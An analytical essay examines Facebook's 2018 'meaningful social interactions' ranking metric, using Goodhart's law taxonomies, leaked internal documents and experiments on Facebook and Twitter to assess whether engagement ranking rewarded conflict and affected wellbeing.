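Zuckerberg's public explanation centred on this kind of panel. When an analyst asked on the January 2018 earnings call how he would define success, he called it a "myth" that Facebook designed the feed to optimize for time, likes or comments. He said the company designed its systems to match the panel's answers, which he called the "ground truth". Fox Business' *Facebook Inc. (FB) Q4 2017 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2018) also records him saying that the new measure would cover conversations away from Facebook that were started by something people saw on it.

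By then, the internal scale was almost six weeks old. It gave points for likes and comments but not for conversations over dinner. In an essay for the Partnership on AI that predates the leaks, Stray, an outsider, understood the call to mean that a new model learned to predict meaningful interactions from the panel's answers. That would have been a different system from the one in the December note, which counted a comment as meaningful if it had five different words.

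The two accounts are partly compatible. Surveys did influence the scale, and Zuckerberg described a direction in which Facebook would move its systems through a series of changes. The company also kept revising the metric. According to Inverse, Mosseri told a conference in February 2018 that Facebook was still "trying to figure out how to best measure" meaningful interactions and that the metric was "definitely evolving".

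But in the December note, surveys were one input among several, and the experiments measured the value of feedback by how much more people posted. If the panel had been the ground truth, Facebook would have started from interactions that people called meaningful, worked out which actions predicted them, and changed the points whenever later answers stopped matching. Investors who heard the call could not have known that the company had already assigned a point value to each button.

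### Four places to use a metric

Saying that Facebook "optimized MSI" could mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can use a metric as an objective. The evidence places MSI at all four, though more firmly at some than at others.

A company goal is a total that the whole company or one of its teams tries to raise, such as revenue or the number of daily visitors. Zuckerberg's new goal for his product teams was of this kind, and Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook used the points system to measure its success. An internal Facebook note, undated but apparently from 2020 or later, lists MSI among the company's "core growth metrics", along with sessions (visits to the site).

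Team goals usually run for six to twelve months. A team is judged by comparing ordinary users with a holdout group, randomly chosen users who do not receive the team's changes. The evidence that MSI worked this way is indirect. Facebook set the weights for half a year at a time, which fits a six-month goal. Cameron and colleagues also list documents about a 2018 holdout for feed ranking, but those documents concern a survey of the users involved, so they don't prove that teams had to hit an MSI target.

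A launch test is used to decide whether to release a particular change, and typically lasts one or two weeks. The evidence here is direct, because the same internal note proposes checking a ranking change for its effects on MSI and sessions as well as on misinformation and inflammatory content.

The ranking function is the formula that orders each user's posts. The prediction that Mosseri announced in January 2018 was used in ranking, and the internal note refers to a "Downstream Share MSI" model inside the ranking system. Whether the ranking function used the same weights as the table is uncertain. The December note set weights for the metric, and Narayanan's reconstruction assumes that the ranking function used them too. By 2021, a like could count for more than a comment for people who tend to express themselves by liking, according to *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*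 (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021).

The levels were connected even if their weights differed. Suppose an engineer tries new ranking weights that increase comments by 2%, entirely through arguments. MSI rises in the launch test, so the change looks good. Six months later, the team's users have a higher MSI than the holdout group, and the company is closer to its goal. Nobody involved has to want more arguments, or even know that there are more. If the launch test had depended on whether users felt closer to their friends, the same change might have failed within two weeks.

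Facebook denied that any one number had this much influence. In written answers to senators, Facebook (2021) said that it evaluated employees on many goals, including safety and the prevalence of objectionable content, and that it would not consider a team successful if the team increased both engagement and problematic content. The internal note partly supports this, since it proposes measuring misinformation and inflammatory content alongside MSI.

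Other measures could give Facebook a reason to try a change, but a large enough fall in MSI could stop it. In April 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to travel down long chains of reshares, in order to reduce false and divisive content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote afterwards in a memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

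## Working out what the score will reward: why conflict ranked high

Once designers have set the points, they can work out which posts will earn the most before any user sees the new feed. In the last example, an argument ranked above a photo because Juan was more likely to comment on it. When the feed ranks a thousand posts this way, almost everything Juan sees can be an argument, even if few of the thousand are arguments and comments are usually a good sign.

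### The top of a ranking

Suppose that Juan has 1,000 candidate posts and that the software ranks them by comments alone. Of these, 900 are friendly and draw 2 comments on average, and 100 are arguments and draw 8. In both groups the counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of posts fall within 2 comments of their group's average. (Real counts can't drop below zero, so the curve is a simplification.)

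If Juan reads the 50 posts with the most comments, the cutoff is about 8 comments. Arguments typically get about that many, so about half of them make the cutoff. For a friendly post, 8 comments is three standard deviations above average, and only about one in 800 gets that many. Juan therefore sees 49 arguments and one friendly post.

Now give each post a value for the people who read it, which the software cannot see. A friendly post is worth one point for every comment, and an argument costs two points however many comments it has. Over all 1,000 posts, comments and value still rise together, with a correlation of 0.24. That is stronger than the 0.15 that Godard and Holtzman found between active use and wellbeing, so an analyst who checked the proxy this way might well approve it. The result depends on how selective the feed is:

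| Posts shown | Friendly | Arguments | Average value per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 500 most-commented | 400 | 100 | 2.6 |
| 200 most-commented | 104 | 96 | 1.8 |
| 50 most-commented | 1 | 49 | −1.8 |

Ranking by comments helps at first because it drops the friendly posts that nobody answered. Once the selection narrows to 200 posts, most of that gain is gone, and at 50 Juan would be much better off with a random selection. AI researchers call this overoptimization. The proxy works on average but fails for the top-ranked posts, which are the ones people see.

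The example only works if arguments draw more comments than other posts. If they averaged 4 comments instead of 8, they would take about 20 of the 50 places, still four times their share of the posts. If they averaged 2, like the other posts, they would take about 5. Whether MSI favored conflict therefore depends partly on whether conflict drew more interaction on Facebook than friendliness did.

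### What drew interaction on Facebook

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about one of its lists, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". Hagey and Horwitz report that the list had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. News videos and articles about self-care and animals were struggling. "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions", Peretti wrote.

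On the December 2017 scale, a significant comment between strangers earns 9 points, with nothing subtracted for hostility. If all 16,000 comments qualified, they earned at least 144,000 points. But Peretti chose the example, and he had a grievance. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for much of its audience, and its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

Facebook's researchers looked for the same pattern in their own data. Metz reports that an internal memo from November 2018, "Does Facebook reward outrage? Posts that generate negative comments get more clicks", found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts carrying them drew more negative comments. Its author also looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed.

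The memo is better evidence than the email because it covers many outlets and comes from people with access to the data. But it measures clicks, which earn no MSI points, and it can't show that the negative comments caused them. A story about a police shooting may attract both clicks and furious comments because of its subject. The cause matters less to someone choosing an objective, though, because a formula that rewards comments will favor both hostile threads and popular links if the two go together.

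Outside researchers have found similar patterns in the language that people share. In a study of nearly 3 million US tweets and Facebook posts, summarised by the Association for Psychological Science, people shared posts about the opposing political party about twice as often as posts about their own. Nearly all the posts about opponents were negative. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in the same study, words referring to the other side had an effect on sharing about 4.8 times as strong as negative words in general. They also cite a 2021 meta-analysis of Twitter research, which found that each moral-emotional word (such as "shameful" or "evil") made a message 12% more likely to be shared, which compounds to about 40% for three such words.

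These studies have two limits as evidence about MSI. The first study covers political posts, mainly from politicians and news outlets, so it has little bearing on non-political posts such as family photos. Also, the platforms were already ranking by engagement when the researchers collected the data. People can share only what they see, so part of the advantage of hostile posts may come from the ranking itself.

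Conflict has a second advantage because some people interact more than others. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, model a platform that ranks news by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight the designers give to likes and shares. In the model, users like or share only items close to their own views, and users with extreme views do so more often.

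Suppose a measured article gets 60 clicks and 2 shares, and a strident one gets 40 clicks and 10 shares. If shares carry no weight (η = 0), the measured article leads by 60 to 40. If each share counts as four clicks (η = 4), the strident one leads by 80 to 68. It then moves up the list, where moderate readers click on it too. As η rises in the model, what people read shifts from a single cluster around the truth toward two camps on either side. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports the same feedback loop in simulations checked against experiments with human participants.

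Facebook's feed was more personalized than this model. If Juan never comments on political posts, the software should learn to show him few of them, and a noisy minority's taste should affect only that minority's feeds. Two features weakened that protection. The downstream MSI boost depended on other people's likely responses, and the feed brought back old posts that Juan's friends had begun to discuss.

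### Regressional and extremal failure

"Goodhart's law" covers several failures that need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. In the paper, G is the goal and M is the metric used as its proxy.

Regressional failure occurs because any imperfect proxy is partly noise. In the simplest version,

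M = G + noise

so the items with the highest M tend to have a high G but also a lot of lucky noise, and they turn out less good than they look. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post in which Garrabrant first set out the four kinds, uses basketball as an example. Height goes with ability, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is 6′3″. In Facebook's case, Wei's dog photo might collect comments simply because he posted it on a quiet Sunday afternoon.

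MSI must have suffered from regressional failure, since comment counts don't measure wellbeing exactly. But this failure is too mild to explain the complaints. Garrabrant points out that if nothing else is wrong, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet. The most-commented posts would do a little less for wellbeing than their counts suggested, but more than average posts. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* favors excluding this case from Goodhart's law, because the name suggests something going unexpectedly wrong.

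The noise can do more damage if it is sometimes enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and shows that if the noise has a thicker tail than the goal (extreme values are much more common), M and G become negatively correlated among the highest values of M. Facebook's scores had a very thick tail, as the rare billion-point posts show. Even so, if the noise is unrelated to quality, the quality of the top posts only falls back toward the average, and something other than this noise must push it below.

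Extremal failure can explain why conflict ranked high. The proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but the relationship breaks at extreme values because the situation there is different. Garrabrant's example is height and basketball ability. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. Among Juan's thousand posts, a higher count at 2 or 3 comments usually means a better-liked friendly post, but a post with 8 comments is almost always an argument.

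Manheim and Garrabrant describe one cause that closely fits how Facebook set its weights. Designers fit a simple rule to cases that nobody has yet optimized, then optimize until they reach cases where the rule no longer holds. Facebook's feedback experiments and Burke and Kraut's comment counts both came from ordinary conditions, but the formula applied their findings to the busiest threads on the site.

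The most direct evidence of extremal failure comes from surveys in which Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that users were more likely to judge a post bad if it had reached many people. According to an internal analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, this was "especially" true of the top 1–2 percent of posts by reach, where "bad" answers were more common than average and "good" answers less common.

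However, reach depends on more than the MSI score, since a celebrity with ten million followers reaches many people under any formula. Users were also judging effects on the world, and someone may enjoy a post that they think is bad for society. By 2020 Facebook had revised the metric several times.

Cunningham and colleagues warn of a subtler problem that arises because platforms rank by both engagement and quality. If restaurants on a street survive by having either good food or a good location, those with the best locations will serve worse food than the others, even though a good location doesn't spoil the cooking. Similarly, if a feed admits posts for being either engaging or good, the two qualities will be negatively correlated within the feed, even if they aren't among all the posts people write.

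A 2019 Facebook analysis avoids the difficulties with reach by using predicted engagement, which is much closer to the ranking score. It found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be low quality on Facebook's internal rating system. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the top of the feed was worse than the middle. They don't show how much of the difference came from the 2018 weights, because Facebook had already ranked by engagement for years.

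### Causal failure

In causal failure, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy directly does not advance the goal. Garrabrant gives the example of someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up the sport to grow taller.

For MSI, closeness is the most likely common cause of comments and wellbeing. Close friends comment on each other's posts and also make each other happier. If the feed prompts Juan to comment on a former colleague's holiday video, the comment count rises, but the two don't become close. Burke and Kraut's study design could not rule out such a common cause.

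The evidence for causal failure is thinner than for extremal failure. Hagey and Horwitz report that the change slowed the fall in comments, according to tests from August 2018, while many users in repeated surveys that summer said their feeds had got worse. Causal failure would produce this pattern, in which the proxy improves but the goal does not. But users would also give those answers if arguments had crowded out other posts.

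Garrabrant's way to tell the two apart is that causal failure disappears if a designer only picks existing cases with a high proxy and does nothing to raise it. Facebook both picked busy posts and made them busier, since ranking a post higher brings it more comments. Separating the effects would take an experiment like the company's earlier ones on feedback, with wellbeing as the outcome.

### Publishers and parties adapt

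Adversarial failure, unlike the cases so far, occurs when other people with goals of their own change their behaviour in response to the formula. Manheim and Garrabrant include cobra effects in this category. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which officials who wanted fewer snakes paid a bounty for dead cobras. They ended up with more snakes because people began breeding cobras to collect the bounty.

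Peretti told Facebook that this pressure made his staff feel they had to "make bad content or underperform". The November 2018 memo predicted that some publishers would do the right thing and others would maximize profits "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

A year later, Facebook's Civic Integrity team thought this was happening. According to an October 2021 *Washington Post* article, reposted as *Right Wing Vs Left Wing Facebook Feeds* (2022), the team wrote that "we are affecting media ecosystems by creating perverse incentives". The team described publishers hiring specialists to repackage other outlets' reporting under more divisive headlines. To illustrate this, it compared clicks per employee and found that small, opinion-heavy sites such as the Daily Wire and Breitbart did better than the *New York Times* or *USA Today*.

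That comparison is weak support, because a site that comments on other people's reporting needs few employees under any ranking formula. Breitbart also lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, according to figures in Hagey and Horwitz, so the change did not simply reward combative publishers. Adaptation may not always lower quality, either. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for engagement and finds that those who rely more on tricks such as clickbait also tend to invest more in quality.

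Political parties described the same pressure. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team blamed the ranking change for shifting its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to an estimated 80% negative. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks got the most engagement and that "you use what works". These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have good reason to blame Facebook for their attack posts. An outside check gave mixed results. A *Washington Post* article reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021) described an analysis of Polish parties' public pages, which found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018, while a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Dominik Batorski, whose firm Sotrender studies social media, found that the opposition Civic Platform had turned negative in 2015,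 after losing an election. The governing party's main page became more positive after 2018. His analysis covered only official pages, so it would have missed attacks that the parties' supporters posted elsewhere.

There is strong evidence that publishers and parties saw an incentive to provoke, because people with different interests in several countries described it independently. The evidence that they acted on it is weaker, and nobody has measured how much of the anger in users' feeds came from deliberate adaptation. Garrabrant suggests keeping a proxy secret so that people can't game it. Facebook never published the weights, but this did not help much, since publishers and parties could watch which of their posts spread and make more like them.

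### Engagement and quality

Tom Cunningham, the lead author of the workshop summary, gives a more general account in *Ranking by Engagement*, on the website of the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who work on platform safety. He observes that engagement is negatively related to quality. On many platforms, the posts that people interact with most are full of clickbait, spam, scams and misinformation.

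He states the argument in terms of covariances, which measure how far two properties of a post rise and fall together. A simplified version shows why even a weak negative link matters. If engagement and quality both follow bell curves, then

average quality of the chosen posts = ρ × i

Here ρ is the correlation between engagement and quality, and i is how far the chosen posts' average engagement is above the average for all posts, with both quality and engagement measured in standard deviations. For the top 5% of posts, i is about 2.06. With a correlation of only −0.2, the chosen posts are on average 0.41 standard deviations below the mean in quality, so a typical one is worse than about two thirds of all posts. If the feed takes the top 0.5%, they are on average 0.58 below.

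Many workshop participants said they had found such negative correlations and that the effects were large, though not everywhere. The correlations were strongest for sharing, especially of posts that had been through a long chain of reshares, and for political and health content. In 2019, for example, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running many of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement elsewhere.

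Reactions showed a similar pattern. A Facebook researcher wrote in a November 2019 memo, quoted by CBS News, that shares and the "angry" and "haha" reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality news, toxic political posts and health misinformation. Reason magazine (2021) objected to the coverage of these findings because the "love" reaction carried the same extra weight as "angry", and users clicked it about 25 times as often (11 billion times a week against 429 million). The formula therefore rewarded affection far more than anger overall.

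The objection is correct about totals across the site, but angry reactions can still be concentrated on a small number of political posts when friendly reactions outnumber them by 25 to 1. Similarly, friendly posts outnumber arguments by nine to one among Juan's candidate posts.

Cunningham also separates low-quality content from what he calls sensitive content, which includes nudity, hate speech and partisan speech. People click on clickbait but come to resent it, so platforms that demote it keep more users in the long run. Sensitive content usually keeps people coming back. When platforms have asked users about it, they have often been disappointed to find that many view it fairly positively.

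Political quarrels could belong to either group. If users resent them, a company that watches retention for long enough has a commercial reason to fix the formula. If users enjoy them, retention will keep rewarding them, and only a direct measure of wellbeing could show any harm. Cunningham's observations suggest that partisan speech often belongs to the second group. In a randomized experiment on Twitter, however, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that engagement ranking chose for them.

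### Whether Facebook could have foreseen it

Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive at Meta, later used the News Feed to explain Goodhart's law. In *Focus On Impact*, he wrote that targeting clicks gets you clickbait, then added, "If you target comments you get quizzes". He was writing with hindsight, since he calls the company Meta, a name it adopted in late 2021.

The remark also describes a different failure from the one Peretti complained about. To limit the meaningless comments that a quiz draws, Mosseri promised to keep demoting engagement bait, and the five-token rule gave trivial comments fewer points. Neither measure affected a long, sincere and furious comment, because both were aimed at people who didn't care about the conversation.

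Some people had predicted this. Nieman Lab (2021) quotes a Facebook employee who asked, "to play devil's advocate", whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". Facebook kept the five-to-one ratio in MSI. According to The Markup, critics outside the company warned in 2018 that polarizing content would flourish as Facebook promoted groups more heavily. The same year, Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

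James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, was more forgiving. He told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the foundations of AI agents, gives his view some support. It says that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour changes sharply as a system optimizes harder. A test that optimized lightly for MSI could have shown only the gains in the second row of the table above.

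Two quick checks would have caught much of the problem. Facebook had records of past posts and the interactions on them, so staff could have scored the previous month's posts with the new weights and read the top 50 for each of a few hundred users. This would have revealed arguments already on the site, but not what publishers later wrote to suit the formula. To anticipate that, the designers needed to ask what a publisher who wanted only points would post.

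Peretti's BuzzFeed list is a fair answer to that question, and BuzzFeed had built its business on content that spread widely on Facebook. Facebook could hardly have predicted how large the effect would be in Poland or Spain, but it could have predicted the direction, and at least one employee did. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, later presented this kind of trouble as routine. "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited", he told Hagey and Horwitz, and said the company had an integrity team to find and reduce them.

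### Facebook's reply

Facebook mainly answered that its critics blamed it for too much. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No", spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Spokeswoman Dani Lever told the *Washington Post* that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook is popular, which she said was not the case.

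Both points are evidence against the claim that Facebook created political hatred, and Lever's is a sound test of it. But Peretti and the company's own researchers had made a narrower complaint, that the new formula ranked hostile posts above better ones and encouraged publishers to produce more of them. That can be true even in a country where polarization is falling for other reasons. To answer the complaint, Facebook would need to compare the feed it introduced in 2018 with the one it replaced.

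Germano and colleagues tried to estimate how the MSI update affected politics. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, they compared people who relied on the internet, particularly Facebook, for political information with people who did not, before and after the update. Relative to the second group, the first became more likely to report extreme positions and more hostile toward political opponents. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, which is hard to verify because the makeup of the group that gets its political information online changes from year to year.

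Evidence from party pages is weaker still. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although the Democratic parties posted more often. But the shift began almost a year after the MSI announcement, and one of the researchers told Engadget that they could not say what caused it without seeing the algorithm (*Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*).

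## Testing the stand-in against its target: the experiments

Facebook compared the feed it introduced in 2018 with the previous one by keeping a holdout group on the old ranking for six months and surveying 100,000 people about how they were doing. Academics have since run their own experiments on Facebook and Twitter, mostly comparing engagement ranking in general with a feed that shows the newest posts first.

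These tests address two separate questions: whether the ranking changed what people saw, and whether it changed their wellbeing. Juan could see twice as many arguments as before and be just as happy with his life, because his feed is a small part of it. He could also be worse off even if his feed barely changed, if one of the few new posts was a cruel remark from his brother.

### Facebook's own tests of MSI

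The 2018 survey found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the MSI changes and the holdout group, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who take the result from the leaked documents in Harvard's archive. Facebook chose the holdout group at random, so the two groups should have been equally happy before the changes. The survey is the most direct public test of MSI against wellbeing, the target that Zuckerberg announced.

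In a holdout test from the same year, MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If 200 of every 1,000 users gave that answer under the old ranking, about 201 gave it under the new one. A 2019 document covered narrower questions, including whether the feed showed people who were important to the user. Even with large samples and a change as big as MSI, the results were barely significant or not significant. Facebook had made the change to bring friends and family back into the feed, so users might have been expected to notice.

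In surveys from the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. But the documents that Hagey and Horwitz describe also contain some favorable results. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and in tests that August the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved, although they spent less time there.

These findings can all be true, partly because the surveys measured different things. A wellbeing survey covers someone's life, and a person who finds their feed irritating may still be content with their job, health and family.

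A rise in the number of top answers also doesn't show how the other answers changed. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 200 are very satisfied, 700 fairly satisfied and 100 dissatisfied before a change. Afterwards, 201 are very satisfied, 659 fairly satisfied and 140 dissatisfied. The number giving the top answer has risen by 0.5%, while the number of dissatisfied users has risen by 40%.

The two methods also make different comparisons. A holdout test compares two groups at the same moment, so anything that affects both groups cancels out. People who say their feed has got worse are comparing it with their memory of an earlier feed, and much else happened in 2018. In March, for example, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, which may have made people like the site less whatever ranking they had. Publishers who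 turned to more provocative posts would also have made the feed worse for both groups. The holdout test would miss a shared decline like this, which the summer surveys could pick up. But the surveys can't show that MSI caused it, and the holdout test is better evidence of cause.

### How small an effect a survey can find

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which lets them compare surveys that use different scales. If people rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is 2 points, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. The average would change by that much if one person in 20 went up by two points and everyone else stayed the same.

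According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Effects of that size are hard to find because people's answers vary so much for other reasons. A common rule of thumb for an experiment with two equal groups is

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations and n is the number of people needed in each group. With that many people, the experiment has about an 80% chance of giving a statistically significant result if the effect is real.

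| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many respondents. If Facebook split its 100,000 respondents evenly, the survey could reliably detect an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. But companies tend to keep holdout groups small, and if only 5,000 of the respondents came from the holdout, the smallest effect the survey could reliably detect would be about 0.04. The result therefore makes a large average effect on wellbeing unlikely, but a small effect in either direction is still possible.

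A small average effect can still matter on a site with two billion users. An average fall of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that one user in 50, or 40 million people, became a full standard deviation less happy. Some platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said they often see large differences between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users, though others said such differences were rare.

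An engineer can almost never tell whether this week's ranking change made people happier. One internal Facebook document from 2020 called measures of users' sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Comment counts, by contrast, are large and change within days. If a company judges each change by whichever metric gives a clear result, it will end up following the proxy even if everyone involved cares about the target.

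### What engagement ranking shows people

The public results of the MSI tests cover satisfaction and usage, not the number of arguments in each group's feed. The best evidence on what people see comes from a 2025 Twitter study led by the computer scientist Smitha Milli, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

In February 2023, Milli's team recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. The differences between the two lists, in standard deviations, were:

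| What participants rated | Engagement ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
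| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average tweet chosen by the ranking would be angrier than about two thirds of the tweets in the newest-first list. Readers felt more of every emotion with the ranked tweets, including happiness. The researchers had expected them to be happier and calmer, since platforms tend to keep changes that bring people back. Readers also slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so the finding that people disliked what the algorithm chose applies only to political tweets.

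The comparison list came from the accounts that each person followed, which largely rules out the common explanation that feeds are angry because people choose to follow angry accounts. The comparison may even understate the effect of Twitter's algorithm. The algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, and writers had probably learned what it rewarded, so both lists reflected some of its influence.

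The study is limited by its sample, which was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and by having participants judge ten tweets from each list at a single moment. Twitter is also more political than a Facebook feed of posts from relatives and hobby groups, so the numbers can't simply be applied to Facebook. But Twitter's ranking, like MSI, was built on predictions of replies, reposts and similar actions, and the result is what one would expect from MSI's point system.

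More recent work on the same platform, now called X, supports the same conclusion. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study in which 715 users completed a questionnaire covering 19 values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers scored the posts in each person's algorithmic feed and in the feed of accounts they followed. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. This is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because a person may be glad to read something they disagree with.

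For conflict to rise to the top, hostile posts must also hold people's attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), using a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. Because the researchers removed the hostility themselves, this is evidence that it causes people to stay longer, whereas the studies that link hostile language with sharing show only a correlation.

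### The 2020 experiments on Facebook

The largest experiments on Facebook's own feed took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta let outside academics work with its researchers. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports main samples of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and says that Meta could not censor the findings. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the academic appointed to observe the project called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda".

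Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the algorithmic feed of some Facebook users with a newest-first feed for three months. These users spent about 20% less time on Facebook. The amount of uncivil content they saw fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds.

Both halves of this result make sense if the ranking score and Meta's other rules had separate effects. The score rewarded posts that people were likely to reply to, which would favor incivility. As Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains, Meta also moved sources that repeatedly shared misinformation down the feed. So the experiment measured the effect of "the algorithm" as a whole, which combined an engagement formula with several years of fixes.

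The newest-first feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes, including polarization, or on political knowledge. A companion experiment on 23,377 users, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Participants saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the other experiment led by Guess, comes closer to testing one part of MSI, because MSI gave up to 30 points for a reshare. It removed every reshared post from some users' feeds for three months. Political news fell from 6.2% of what people saw to 2.5%, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by about a third. Polarization did not change, and people knew less about the news, because reshares carried more reliable than unreliable news.

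Surprisingly, the feeds without reshares contained more uncivil content. One likely reason is the mix of posts that replaced the reshares. Iyer reports that the share of posts from friends fell by 10 percentage points and the share from groups rose by 8, and strangers in groups may argue more than friends do. Removing reshares is therefore a poor test of what would happen if Facebook kept them but gave them fewer points.

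A more serious problem with the newest-first experiment is that Meta had altered the ordinary feed used as the comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which it called "break-glass" measures. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Some of them pushed down news from untrustworthy sources, so the ordinary algorithm may have looked better than it normally was. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

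In the experiment, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24% throughout, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78, and the gap would have been roughly 22% instead of 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began only in early November, about six weeks into the experiment, and the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently. The dispute largely doesn't affect the finding that the newest-first feed showed less uncivil content.

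Even without the emergency changes, the experiment would not have tested MSI, because the alternative was a newest-first feed, which Facebook had abandoned long before 2018.

Turning an algorithm off may also be a poor way to learn what turning it on did. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active X users to an algorithmic or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm moved about 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on current issues, but those who switched the other way did not move back. Users of the algorithmic feed had started to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts after the algorithm was turned off. If something similar happened on Facebook, the newest-first feeds in the 2020 experiment may still have reflected years of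 the algorithm's influence.

Facebook's 2018 holdout avoids most of this problem because it withheld the new ranking from people instead of taking it away later.

### Wellbeing on and off the platform

The X experiment also measured life satisfaction. Seven weeks of the algorithmic feed changed what people read and whom they followed, but had no measurable effect on how they felt about their lives. People who switched to it scored 0.03 standard deviations worse, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error was about 0.07 either way, so the true effect could be anything from a slight improvement to a loss of 0.1.

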